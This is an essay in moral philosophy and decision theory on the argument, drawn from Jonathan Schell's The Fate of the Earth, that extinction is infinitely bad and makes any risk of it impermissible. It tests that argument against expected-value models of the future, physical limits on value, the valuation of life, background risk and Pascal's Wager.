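# The argument that infinitely bad extinction makes every extinction risk impermissible

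## The argument that any risk of extinction is forbidden

Human extinction would end the lives of everyone then alive and prevent all the lives that might have followed. One argument in moral philosophy holds that extinction would therefore be infinitely bad, and that any chance of an infinitely bad outcome, however small, amounts to an infinite loss. It concludes that no one may do anything that carries a risk of extinction. The argument belongs to both ethics and decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its most famous statement comes from a book about nuclear weapons.

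In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) wrote that the risk of extinction may be fractional but the stake is infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that nobody has a right to take this gamble, because losing it would be final for everyone.

The sentence comes at the end of the first of the book's three parts, after some ninety pages on what a full-scale nuclear war would do. Schell counted about fifty thousand warheads in the world, together having 1.6 million times the explosive yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and went through their likely effects on the ozone layer, the climate, crops and ocean food chains. He granted that a war might never come, and that extinction might be unlikely even if it did. The two sides might hold back part of their arsenals, the damage to the ozone layer might be moderate, and the ecosphere might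 withstand even severe damage. He then used the appeal to infinity to argue that the possibility of extinction is morally the same as the certainty of it, and that people must deal with nuclear weapons as though they knew that using them would end the species.

The fear of extinction by war predated Schell's 1982 book. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had warned of "universal death" about a decade after the first atomic bomb, as The New York Review of Books recounts. But Schell published at a tense moment. Joseph Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, recalls the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the rhetoric of Ronald Reagan's presidency and a movement for a nuclear freeze (a halt to further warhead production) that brought millions of people into the streets. Brian Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, identified three basic points in the book, one of which was that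 extinction matters immeasurably more than the largest massacre short of it. The claim was also used outside the peace movement. David Cheshier, in *Is It More Important to Protect Rights or Avert War?*, reported that student debaters had read Schell's passage aloud for almost twenty years to argue that a nuclear risk outweighs any competing good, including rights.

Cheshier, who directed debate at Georgia State University, cautioned the debaters that Schell cannot have meant to treat every act that might conceivably end in nuclear war as certain extinction, because someone who believed that could not decide which shoe to put on first. He is probably right about Schell. The general argument is still worth stating, because the arithmetic of infinity applies to any risk of extinction, not only to nuclear weapons.

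### The premises

An outcome's disvalue is a number that represents how bad it is, with larger numbers for worse outcomes. The argument runs as follows.

1. Extinction has infinite disvalue, that is, a disvalue greater than every finite one.
2. An act's expected loss is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its disvalue.
3. An infinite expected loss outweighs any finite benefit.
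4. An act whose expected loss outweighs every possible benefit is impermissible.

Therefore any act with a positive probability of extinction is impermissible.

Premise 2 is the usual way to quantify risk. Suppose a house has a one in a hundred chance of flooding each year, and a flood would cost the owner 50,000 euros. The expected loss is 0.01 × 50,000, or 500 euros a year. A barrier that costs 300 euros a year would cut the chance to one in a thousand, which lowers the expected loss to 50 euros. The total with the barrier is 350 euros a year, so the barrier is worth having. If a flood would cost only 20,000 euros, the totals are 200 euros without the barrier and 320 with it, so the owner does better to take the risk. A change in the size of the loss, its probability or the price of avoiding it can reverse the answer.

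Now put an infinite disvalue in place of the 50,000. One-thousandth of an infinite disvalue is still infinite. If it were some finite number N, the whole would be 1,000 × N, which is finite too, and that contradicts the starting point. The same reasoning works for one-millionth, or for any other positive fraction. Nor does it help to add or subtract a finite amount, since an infinite quantity less 300 still exceeds every finite number. The same step appears, for gains, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*:

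∞ × p + f × (1 − p) = ∞

Here p is the probability of the infinite outcome and f is the finite value of the other one. The step requires p to be above zero and not infinitesimal (smaller than every positive real number). Neither p nor f then affects the result, because an infinite loss multiplied by any such probability is still infinite and outweighs every finite consideration. This effect, called swamping, is also why Schell could equate the possibility of extinction with its certainty, since ∞ × 0.01 and ∞ × 1 are equal.

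Premise 3 follows almost directly from what "infinite" means. Premise 4 is the ethical step, and it is easy to accept too quickly, because an act whose harm exceeds any good it could possibly do seems clearly wrong. But the usual rule in decision theory is to compare the options and choose the one with the best expectation, if there is one, whereas premise 4 makes an act wrong regardless of the alternatives. Premise 3 also covers only finite benefits, while premise 4 covers every possible benefit, so the argument relies on the unstated assumption that no option offers an infinite benefit.

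### Hold and Launch

A small example illustrates the difference between finite and infinite disvalue. A government must choose between two options. Hold has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and brings no benefit. Launch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction and brings a certain benefit of 1 unit. Let D be the disvalue of extinction in the same units. The expected loss of Hold is D/1,000,000, and the expected loss of Launch, after subtracting the benefit, is D/1,000 − 1.

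| Disvalue of extinction (D) | Expected loss of Hold | Expected loss of Launch | Smaller expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | −0.9 (a net gain) | Launch |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 999 | Hold |
| Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Neither |

If D is finite, the two options have equal expected losses when D × (1/1,000 − 1/1,000,000) = 1, or when D is about 1,001. Hold has the smaller expected loss only if D is larger than that. A larger benefit from Launch raises this break-even point. If Launch brought a billion units, Hold would be the better choice only if extinction were worse than about a trillion.

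If D is infinite, there is no break-even point, and raising Launch's benefit from one unit to a billion makes no difference. Premises 1 to 4 make Launch impermissible, as a defender of the argument wants. But Hold also carries a positive probability of extinction, so the same premises make it impermissible too.

This kind of reasoning predates Schell. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal multiplied a probability by an infinite reward to argue that one should wager on God, though later critics disputed whether the inference was valid. Hans Jonas reversed the wager in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He treated the boundless stake as something people already had, the existence of mankind, and argued that no one was entitled to risk it for a gain that might never come.

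### Two positions close to the argument

Someone can think extinction enormously bad, worse than anything else that could happen, and still reject the argument. In the same nuclear debate, Jefferson McMahan's *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986) defended the view that it is of the utmost moral importance to ensure that future generations exist. From this he argued that the United States would do better to disarm unilaterally and rely on non-nuclear defence than to continue its policy of deterrence. His conclusion is about as radical as Schell's, but he reaches it by comparing probabilities. He argued that nuclear war would be a far greater evil than Soviet domination, and that giving up deterrence would lower the probability of war without raising the probability of domination by a significantly larger amount.

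McMahan notes that the more important it is to prevent nuclear war, the more extra risk of Soviet domination one should accept for a given reduction in the risk of war. This trade-off requires a rate of exchange, and no such rate exists if one side has infinite disvalue. He also concedes that his case would be less likely to succeed if deterrence carried only a very low probability of nuclear war, because there would be little risk left to remove. A defender of the infinite argument has no reason to concede this. Faced with Hold and Launch, someone reasoning as McMahan does would ask whether D is above or below 1,001. D might be far above 1,001, but a large enough benefit or a small enough probability could still change the verdict.

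The other position is an absolute duty not to endanger mankind. Its best source is Schell himself, who gives a case against extinction in the second part of his book that involves no multiplication. People judge things by standards such as usefulness, justice, beauty or the common good, and each of these presupposes human beings who apply it. Mankind therefore cannot be weighed against the goods it measures, since man, Schell says, is the measurer and is himself measureless. On this view, sacrificing the species for liberty would be like burning down a house to redecorate the living room.

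Schell directs this against the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who held in 1958 that people could risk all life, not only an individual's, for the sake of a life worth living. Schell replies that an individual can give up his life for others, but the species already includes all the others. In practice, the sacrifice Jaspers describes would be one or two countries risking everyone else, including future generations.

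"Measureless" and "infinite" have different implications in this argument. An infinite disvalue is still a quantity, and one can multiply it by a probability of one in a thousand. If mankind's worth is not a quantity at all, there is nothing to multiply, and something else must determine what a duty to protect mankind requires. Schell takes the duty to rule out pushing the world into nuclear hostilities, which may run out of control. Someone who accepts such a duty can say that Launch gambles with mankind and Hold does not. They must still explain how much risk makes an act a gamble, which Schell does not do. But the duty is compatible with a threshold above zero, whereas premises 1 to 4 are not.

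Schell also holds that preventing extinction does not justify every action, and he rejects committing crimes for that end. His examples come from détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers in the 1970s, when Soviet authorities denounced critics of the regime as "wreckers of détente" and President Nixon offered his "structure of peace" as compensation for his violations of the Constitution. This limit would be hard to defend if extinction were literally infinitely bad, since a crime of finite badness that removed the whole risk of extinction would replace an infinite expected loss with a finite one. So it seems fair to take Schell at his word when he introduces the infinity as "a mathematical analogy". The argument in premises 1 to 4 instead takes the infinity literally.

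### Where the replies strike

A common objection to premise 4 starts from the result for Hold. If every available option carries some probability of extinction, then every option is impermissible, and the argument gives no guidance. One repair is to rank the options by their probability of extinction. This keeps extinction infinitely bad but gives up premise 4, because an act with an infinite expected loss can be permissible when all the alternatives are riskier.

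Premise 3 does not apply when the cautious option also carries a risk of extinction, because the benefit of avoiding that risk is infinite too, and the premise does not cover infinite benefits. Nye replies to Schell partly in this way, arguing that unilateral disarmament also has dangers and that duties to future generations do not require "the absence of all risk".

One reply to premise 2 is that some probabilities are too small to count, so an agent may treat a tiny enough chance of extinction as zero instead of multiplying it by an infinite loss. This reply is also useful when the possible loss is finite, because a tiny probability of an enormous loss can still dominate a calculation.

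Some objections to premise 1 reject more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics of Pascal find the notion of infinite utility suspect, and their doubt also applies to infinite disvalue. Others would give extinction a finite disvalue, however large, or set one upper limit on the disvalue of all outcomes. Without premise 1, the choice between Hold and Launch becomes like the choice about the flood barrier, and the dispute is over the size of D.

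## Whether extinction is infinitely bad

People who call extinction infinitely bad can mean different things. They may mean that human history would otherwise go on forever, so the value extinction destroys adds up without limit. They may mean that no benefit, however large, could compensate for it. Or they may only mean that it would be extremely bad, and use "infinitely" as a figure of speech.

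Calling extinction "infinitely bad" as a figure of speech does not support the argument, because it leaves D finite. Some economists' formulas also contain an infinite disutility, but it usually results from the shape of the chosen function, not from a view about what extinction would destroy. An endless future and a priceless loss need more attention, because each gives a reason to think D really is infinite.

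### An endless future

Suppose a century of human existence has some value v. If humanity survives this century, there will be another worth v, then another, and so on. An endless series of v's has an infinite sum. Extinction now would destroy all of it, so extinction would be infinitely bad.

The weak point is that nobody can count on all those centuries. David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, studied a simple model of this, which he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It makes three assumptions. Every century has the same value v. Humanity faces the same probability r of extinction in every century. And nothing of value happens after extinction. The model counts a century's value only if humanity gets through that century. The probability of getting through the first is 1 − r, the probability of getting through the first two is (1 − r)², and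 so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

To find the sum, multiply both sides by (1 − r). Each term on the right becomes the next one along, so the result is the same series without its first term. Subtracting this from the original leaves only that first term:

V − (1 − r)V = v(1 − r)

The left side is rV, and so

V = v(1 − r)/r

The series has infinitely many terms, but its sum is finite for any r above zero. At a risk of 20% per century, Thorstad's figure for a pessimistic view, V is 0.8/0.2, or four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it is 0.999/0.001, or 999 centuries' worth.

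One might object that later centuries could be much better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. Thorstad considers cases in which the Nth century from now is N or N² times as valuable as the present one. The sums become v(1 − r)/r² and v(1 − r)(2 − r)/r³, which are much larger but still finite.

| Extinction risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
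|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 20v | 180v |
| 2% | 49v | 2,450v | 242,550v |
| 0.1% | 999v | 999,000v | about 2 billion v |

V is the value lost if extinction happens today and the alternative is a future with risk r in every century, so it can serve as D in the choice between Hold and Launch. Suppose Launch's certain benefit is worth a whole century of human existence, so that v is 1 unit. If every century has the same value, D is 4 at a risk of 20% per century and 999 at a risk of 0.1%. Both are below the break-even point of about 1,001, so Launch has the smaller expected loss. At a risk of one in two thousand, D would be 1,999 and Hold would be the better choice.

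The more dangerous the future is, the less humanity loses by going extinct. Thorstad uses this against the view that reducing extinction risk is astronomically important because the risk is so high. On the simple model, removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly v, whatever r is. Humanity would be sure of this century, worth v, and would then face its usual prospect, worth V. If the risk remains, humanity has only the usual prospect.

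These results depend on the risk staying constant and on the value growing slowly enough. If the value of each century instead grows at a fixed rate g, each term of the series is (1 + g)(1 − r) times the one before, and the sum is infinite if that factor is 1 or more. At a risk of 20%, growth of 25% per century is enough. That is only about 0.22% a year, although it would have to continue forever.

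The risk could also fall. If it started at 20% and halved every century, humanity would have about a 65% chance of never going extinct, and the expected value of the future would be infinite. The sum can be infinite even if extinction is certain. If the risk were one in two in the first century, one in three in the second, one in four in the third, and so on, the probability of surviving n centuries would be 1/(n + 1). That probability approaches zero, so humanity would certainly die out eventually, but the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit.

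Thorstad calls his version of falling risk the time of perils hypothesis, on which risk is high for some centuries and then drops to a low level if humanity survives them. If the risk is 20% per century for five centuries and 0.1% per century afterward, humanity has about a 33% chance of reaching the safer period, and the future is worth about 330 centuries. If the later risk were one in a million instead, the future would be worth about 328,000 centuries. Lowering the later risk can make the total as large as one likes, but the total is infinite only if that risk is exactly zero forever. Thorstad doubts the hypothesis even in its finite form.

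### A small credence in lasting safety

A defender of premise 1 can accept all of this and reply that nobody should be certain of it. Suppose someone is 99.9% confident that the risk is 20% in every century, and gives the remaining 0.1% to the possibility that humanity lasts forever. The expected value of the future is then

0.999 × 4v + 0.001 × ∞ = ∞

The four centuries make no difference, because of swamping.

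The expected value of the future can be infinite without any credence in a risk of exactly zero. Suppose someone thinks every value of r between 0 and 20% is equally likely. The chance that r is between 0.1% and 1% is ten times the chance that it is between 0.01% and 0.1%, but futures in the lower range are worth about ten times as much. So each range adds roughly the same amount to the average, between eleven and twelve centuries. There are infinitely many such ranges on the way down to zero, so the average is infinite.

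Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total value of every option infinite or undefined. They note that if humanity survives this century, its descendants might one day be able to create new universes, or simulate infinitely many minds by carrying out infinitely many computations in a finite time. Actions today that raise the probability of survival therefore also raise the probability of an infinite future, perhaps only very slightly.

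The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it changes premise 1. The original premise was that extinction would destroy something of infinite value. Under the amended premise, extinction would probably destroy a few centuries' worth of value, and the expected loss is infinite only because of a hypothesis the speaker considers almost certainly false. The amended premise would still be enough for the rest of the argument, since premises 2 and 3 concern only expected values.

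The reply also assumes that an endless future would be good. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) collects reasons for doubting this. Derek Parfit, who did much to convince philosophers that extinction matters, wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people. Others point to the suffering that humans cause animals, which may well increase. If v is negative, an endless series of centuries adds up to an infinite loss, which extinction would prevent.

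Someone who insists on a small credence in an endless good future has little ground for refusing a small credence in an endless bad one. With both, the expected value includes an infinite gain and an infinite loss, and it is undefined because infinity minus infinity has no value. To get an infinite expected loss from extinction, the defender has to take one remote possibility seriously and rule out the other completely. This is probably the most serious problem for the reply.

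In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his paper, Thorstad gives other replies to the suggestion that survival might have infinite value. The first is that giving weight to very small chances of infinite value invites the charge of fanaticism, the view that any tiny probability of a large enough gain or loss outweighs any certain modest one. The second is that decision theory for infinite values is still unsettled, so it may be prudent not to draw practical conclusions from it. Neither reply shows that the loss from extinction is finite. The third bears on that issue because it questions whether humans could produce infinite value, given that only a finite amount of space lies within our future light cone, the region that anything sent out from here could ever reach.

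### Physical limits on value

Sandberg and Manheim (2021) give the fullest version of that last answer in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*. They argue that the value at stake in a decision is finite unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways, so calling it "infinite" can only be hyperbole.

They begin with economic growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would be 10^860 times its present size in 100,000 years. In that time humanity could at best settle the Milky Way, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and nothing travels faster than light. Even if people immediately turned the galaxy's entire mass into human beings, each producing a million dollars of value every year, the return on everything humanity could invest today would be only about 0.08% a year. Over longer periods, the amount of matter within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any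 steady percentage growth eventually exceeds that.

This closes one gap in the constant-risk model, where the sum could be infinite if value grew by a fixed percentage forever. If value grows no faster than some power of time, the sum is finite for any constant risk above zero.

Sandberg and Manheim then argue that even a perfectly safe civilisation would run out of room and time. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so most galaxies are already too far away to reach from Earth, even at the speed of light. The reachable part lies within about 14.5 billion light-years. In the far future, the protons in ordinary matter decay and black holes evaporate, leaving a thin scatter of particles that cannot support life or thought. So even if r is zero until then, V is v times a finite number of centuries.

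They argue that infinite value can't be packed into a finite time because a region of given size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. One standard limit gives about 8 × 10^121 bits for the whole reachable universe. With finitely many bits, there are finitely many possible states of the world. If someone ranks all of these from worst to best, the best is a finite number of steps above the worst. Any being that assigns value must also do so with a physical brain or computer, which has similar limits.

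The argument assumes that there is a single universe, which obeys the laws as physicists now understand them. It also assumes that value is either a function of the physical world or something that physical minds can represent, and that only what a decision can causally affect matters to the decision. Someone who thinks that infinitely many lives elsewhere in the universe matter, even if no one can reach them, can accept the physics and still reject the conclusion.

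Current physics might also turn out to be wrong. Sandberg and Manheim admit that they cannot refute this worry, but they give reasons to discount it. Newton and Einstein added to the understanding of gravity without abolishing it, and new theories have tended to tighten the limits on what can happen. Future changes in science need not favour infinities. For settlement to continue forever, several independent findings would all have to be wrong, including the accelerating expansion of the universe and the decay of matter.

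Tarsney and Wilkinson similarly think that humans can probably affect only a finite part of the universe. They think the possibilities for infinite value in our causal future have much weaker support than the claim that the universe as a whole is infinite. The possibility they find closest to established physics involves minds that form from random fluctuations long after all ordinary life has ended. Present choices may alter which of these minds appear, but nobody could predict how, so every option has the same prospects in this respect and the fluctuations don't affect the comparison between options.

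None of this brings the probability of infinite value down to zero. Sandberg and Manheim concede in their conclusion that any probability of their being wrong leads to an infinite expected value, as in Pascal's wager. In *The upper limit of value*, a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter put the chance that physicists are mistaken about finitude above 0.1%, and thought this much too large to dismiss as one might an absurdly small probability. Launch also has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. A government that ignores a one-in-a-thousand chance that physics allows infinite value would need some reason for taking Launch's equal chance of extinction seriously.

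Sandberg and Manheim have two responses to the problem of tiny chances. They argue that the usual reasons for going by expected value do not apply here. A person who takes many favourable gambles can expect the losses to even out, and a trader can hedge a risk, but which physical laws are true is a single question, and nobody can hedge against the answer. This may well be right, but it is an objection to premise 2, since the expectation is still infinite even if nobody should act on it.

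They also argue that some probabilities are too small to mean anything. Their example is a man called Robert, who passes up a guaranteed dollar for a one-in-10^100 chance of 100 billion dollars. A bank statement showing the money would not convince him that he had won, since a forged or mistaken statement would be far more likely. Newspaper reports, the word of everyone he knows, and any other evidence he could collect would not be enough either, so he is choosing something that he could never believe had happened. Sandberg and Manheim conclude that there is a lowest probability that can matter for decisions, and suggest that it is about one divided by the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe.

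That limit is far too low to rule out that current physics is wrong. Physicists have changed their minds about fundamental matters before, and on far weaker evidence than Robert would need. The physical argument therefore gives good reason to believe that extinction would be only finitely bad. Someone who insists on using the expected loss can still say that this loss is infinite, but must then explain why the small chance of an endless bad future does not count too.

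### A loss that no price could cover

A person can call extinction infinitely bad without any view about how long the future will be, since they may think no amount of lesser goods could make up for it. Sandberg and Manheim discuss preferences of this kind, which philosophers call lexical, after the order of words in a dictionary, where all words beginning with A come before any beginning with B.

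Their example is someone who would always take one banana over any number of blueberries. The Milky Way contains enough matter for at most about 3 × 10^45 blueberries. If this person values a banana at a finite amount, slightly more than that many blueberries, they will still make the same choices between definite quantities of fruit. So judging extinction worse than any amount of anything else does not require treating it as infinitely bad, provided the amount of everything else is limited.

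A finite value can replace the infinite one when outcomes are certain, but not when they are risky. With the finite value, the person should accept a one-in-10^50 chance of losing the banana to get one extra blueberry. Someone who thought a banana was infinitely better would refuse. The extinction argument is entirely about risk, and Sandberg and Manheim can extend the finite value to risky choices only by relying on their lowest meaningful probability.

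It is more useful to ask how people treat the risk of a loss that they would not accept for any price, such as their own death. *Trying to Value a Life* (Broome, 1978) examines how economists put a monetary value on human life when judging government projects. One common method values a loss at the smallest payment that the person who suffers it would accept as full compensation. If death would be immediate and the person could not leave the money to anyone, no finite payment would be enough, because money is no use to the dead. On this method, the monetary cost of such a death is therefore infinite.

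It seems to follow that governments should reject every project that kills anyone, however great its benefits. Broome thought this could not be right, since a project might spare millions of people great suffering and still be bound to kill someone. The economist E. J. Mishan had proposed a way to avoid this conclusion. Projects usually raise many people's risk of dying by a little, rather than killing people who are identifiable in advance, and people do accept finite sums for small risks.

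Mishan's observation is also an objection to infinite disvalue. Suppose someone would refuse any sum for certain death but accepts 10 euros for an additional one-in-100,000 risk of it. If their death had infinite disvalue, the expected loss would be infinite and 10 euros could not compensate for it. If the choice is reasonable, then for risks of that size the disvalue of their death is at most 100,000 times 10 euros, or a million euros. People often make choices like this, such as driving across town to save a little money. Either nearly everyone is very irrational, or death is not infinitely bad for them in the sense that premise 1 needs.

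Broome did not think the sums people accept for risks were a proper way to value deaths. Suppose a project will certainly kill some people, and a computer has put their names in a sealed box. If someone opened the box, those people would refuse every offer and the economists would reject the project. While it stays closed, everyone accepts a little money for a small risk, and the project goes ahead. Or suppose one project will kill one known person, and another will kill a thousand people whom nobody can yet identify. On Mishan's method the second project is better. And if people cannot tell a one-in-ten-million chance of death from no chance at all, a country of fifty million could kill five of its citizens at random and record no cost. Broome says that in each case the government takes unfair advantage of ignorance, because it knows that someone will die and that no payment would be adequate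 for that person.

Extinction risks differ from Broome's examples, in which some people are sure to die and only their names are unknown. With Launch, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies and a 0.1% chance that everyone does. Broome's complaint therefore does not carry over easily, and people's willingness to accept small risks for small sums still counts as evidence against an infinite disvalue. This evidence is limited because it concerns risks that people take with their own lives. It does not settle what risks they may impose on others, least of all on future generations, who cannot consent.

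Broome's way out of the paradox is more damaging to premise 1 than Mishan's. He says he has found a difficulty in measuring the value of life with money, and denies having shown that life is infinitely valuable. He compares this with trying to compensate people in roses. Perhaps no number of roses would make up for a day of rain, but nobody would conclude that a day of fine weather is infinitely valuable. Roses are a poor measure of large losses, and money, although better, is not good enough for life and death. His calculation for a utilitarian (someone who wants to maximise the sum of welfare) supports the same conclusion. The payment needed to compensate a dead person is infinite, but each euro of it adds nothing to their welfare, so the loss of welfare may be finite.

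The same applies to extinction. No payment could compensate for it, because nobody would be left to receive the money. But its infinite price doesn't show that extinction is infinitely bad, because a loss can be finite even if no amount of money could make up for it.

### Losses that do not depend on an endless future

Most accounts of why extinction would be bad do not involve an endless sum. The simplest is that everyone would die. Mogensen calls this obviously horrific, but notes that many people think it is not the only terrible thing about extinction. Billions of people now alive will die anyway, many of them horribly and too early, but unlike in an extinction, others will survive them. About eight billion deaths are a finite loss, unless a single death is already infinitely bad. If it were, the argument would make ordinary risks of killing one person just as impermissible as risks of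 extinction.

Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. As Thorstad describes it, Parfit thought the second war many times worse, even though it involves only slightly more deaths. It would also prevent all future lives, leave projects forever incomplete, and end all nations, cultures, families, art, science and philosophy. "Many times worse" is a finite comparison, which is hard to make if extinction is infinitely bad and the other war is not, since no finite multiple of a finite loss is infinite.

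On several of these views, the end of projects and cultures matters whether or not humanity would have lasted for millions of years. A cathedral that nobody will finish is a loss to the people who began it, and a language that nobody will speak again is a loss to those who cared about it. These losses could be enormous, but there are finitely many of them, and nothing in these accounts makes any one of them infinite.

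Mogensen also describes the view that people should conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. On this view, extinction is bad in roughly the way that destroying a great work of art is bad, and the size of the loss depends on the value of what exists now. A defender of the argument could still say that humanity's value is infinite, but that would restate premise 1, and the conservative view gives no independent reason to believe it.

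Of the accounts in Mogensen's introduction, only the one that counts all the flourishing lives still to come has a total that could grow without limit. Even on that account, the size of the loss depends on what would have happened otherwise, and Mogensen raises a puzzle about this. If a catastrophe wipes out humanity on a particular day, the most similar world in which it does not may be one where the same cause wipes out humanity a few weeks later. The loss from extinction on that day would then be very small.

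Philosophers face the same difficulty over the harm of death. Suppose a bus kills a young woman who steps off the kerb without looking. Almost nobody accepts that the accident deprived her of only a few weeks of life, on the grounds that she might otherwise have survived the crash with terrible injuries and died soon afterwards. The formula v(1 − r)/r avoids this difficulty by averaging over all the ways the future might go, which seems the better comparison for someone deciding whether to run the risk. But its answer is only as reliable as the estimate of r.

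## Why background risk makes every option come out the same

Even if extinction is infinitely bad, the argument can favour one option over another only if at least one of them has no probability of extinction, and every real option has some. An asteroid, a volcanic eruption, a pandemic or a war started by others could kill everyone whether the government picks Hold or Launch. Background risk is the probability of extinction that remains whatever an agent does.

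Past mass extinctions give a rough figure for the natural part of the background risk. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, note that major mass extinctions have occurred at intervals of millions of years over the past 500 million years, possibly because meteor impacts and volcanoes filled the atmosphere with gas and dust. Suppose that only one such event every hundred million years would kill every human. The chance of one in any century is then about one in a million, which is all of Hold's risk.

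A government could lower the probability of extinction below Hold's, for instance by stocking deep shelters for part of the population. To bring it to zero, the government would have to be certain that no cause of extinction, including those nobody has thought of, could reach the people in the shelters.

With an infinite D, swamping then gives Hold and Launch the same expected loss, even though Launch's risk is a thousand times larger, since 0.000001 × ∞ and 0.001 × ∞ − 1 are both ∞. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made the same observation about heaven. By the usual rule, a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance must rank equally, since 0.99 × ∞ = 0.01 × ∞. Swamping removes Launch's benefit from the calculation, as a defender of the argument wants, but it also removes the difference between a small risk and a large one.

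### The coin, the die and any act at all

Alan Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, developed this observation, and a related one by Antony Duff, into a proof that Pascal's argument is invalid. Someone could therefore accept all its premises and still reject its conclusion.

Hájek's version of Pascal's argument has three premises. The first is that a rational person gives God's existence some positive probability. The second is that wagering for God brings an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has a finite value. The third is that a rational person performs the act with the greatest expected value, when there is one. Pascal concludes that one must wager for God, assuming that only this act has an infinite expected value.

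But other acts have it too. Someone could toss a fair coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected value of doing this is

½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite number) = ∞

They could also roll a die and wager for God only on a six, or only if their lottery ticket wins next week. Hájek even allows a plan to wager for God if they see a meteor pass through a mountain by quantum tunnelling. These plans, which decision theorists call mixed strategies, all have the same infinite expected value as wagering for God outright, so Pascal's premises give no reason to prefer the outright wager.

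Hájek then argues that the coin and the die are unnecessary, because whatever people do today, there is some chance that they will end up wagering for God. Someone who goes out for a beer may convert next year, and so may someone who worships the devil. However small that chance is, multiplying it by an infinite reward gives an infinite expected value. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers use the example of tying a shoe, which on Pascal's premises has as much expected value as a lifetime of devotion.

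This step requires everyone's chance of converting to be above zero. Hájek supports it with regularity, the principle that a rational person gives probability zero only to contradictions. One reason for the principle is that a probability of zero can never rise under the standard way of learning from evidence. A person multiplies the old probability by a factor that reflects how well the evidence fits, and zero times any factor is zero. Someone who gave an asteroid impact probability zero would have to keep it at zero even after seeing an asteroid approach.

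Not everyone accepts regularity. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the example of a radium atom that could decay at any moment. The probability that it decays at exactly noon is zero, because time is continuous, and yet it might. Hájek's argument doesn't need regularity, however, because it is enough that people do in fact give some positive probability to converting, for whatever reason. A positive probability of extinction is easier to establish, since asteroids and volcanoes are known dangers. Regularity matters mainly for an option that seems perfectly safe, because it rules out being certain that the option is safe.

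### Why an infinite loss differs from an infinite prize

If every option carries some risk of an infinitely bad extinction, then all options are equally bad. Pascal's infinite prize similarly makes all options equally good when each has some chance of winning it. If losses count as negative, Hold and Launch both have an expected value of −∞, and adding Launch's one unit of benefit leaves it at −∞.

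The change of sign also affects how much of the proof carries over. When the infinite value is a prize, a mixed strategy with any chance of winning it has an infinite expected value. But suppose extinction is infinitely bad and one option, Safe, has no probability of extinction. A government that tossed a coin between Safe and Launch would have an infinite expected loss, because of the half chance of launching. A government that simply chose Safe would have a finite expected loss, so the coin toss would be worse than Safe.

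The coin and die examples therefore refute Pascal's argument without weakening the argument about extinction. The extinction argument is weakened by the claim that every act has some chance of the infinite outcome, because then Safe is not a possible option.

For the same reason, a defender cannot use the best-known reply to the coin and the die. Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, points out that someone who rolls the die and loses is back where they started. If rolling was rational before, it is rational again, and they should keep rolling until they win. They can expect to win eventually with probability 1, so they might as well wager for God now. Hájek had said that a person who loses the toss still has an infinite expectation. Monton denies this, and compares the loser to the holder of a ticket with a 10% chance of winning 500 dollars. The ticket is worth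 50 dollars before the draw and nothing once it has lost.

Whether or not this answers the coin toss, Monton concedes that it does not help with people who have some chance of coming to believe without trying. Their ordinary lives already have infinite expected value, and he offers them no reason to try. A government that chooses Hold is in a similar position, because its expected loss is infinite even though it is not trying to cause extinction.

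### Three possible verdicts

If Hold and Launch have the same infinite expected loss, we can't tell from the arithmetic alone what the government may do. The answer also depends on the rule for choosing between options.

| Verdict | Rule that leads to it | What it implies for Launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every option is impermissible | An infinite expected loss makes an act wrong, whatever the alternatives | Wrong, but no more so than Hold |
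| Every option is permissible | An act is permissible if no alternative has a smaller expected loss | Allowed |
| No verdict | Expected losses guide a choice only when they single out a best option | Open, until some other consideration decides |

Premise 4 leads to the verdict that every option is impermissible, which would give the government a duty to avoid both Hold and Launch. It cannot do that, since Hold is what happens if it does nothing. The verdict therefore conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can", on which nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Pascal insisted that the choice was unavoidable in his case too, since declining to wager for God counts as wagering against. Hájek appeals to a similar principle when he says that rationality cannot require the impossible. He therefore takes Pascal to ask people to cultivate belief in God, which they can do, rather than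 to believe at will.

A defender could reply that some choices are tragic and that "ought" does not always imply "can". Nye, writing about nuclear policy, quotes Isaiah Berlin's remark that the possibility of tragedy can never be wholly eliminated from human life, and accepts that people who trade one value against another often feel they have dirty hands. But people in tragic situations can usually still look for the lesser evil, and here there is none because the two expected losses are equal. This kind of tragedy would also be strange, since it would arise whenever anyone did anything, including tying a shoe. Because the verdict applies to every act, it cannot show what is wrong with Launch in particular, as the argument was supposed to do.

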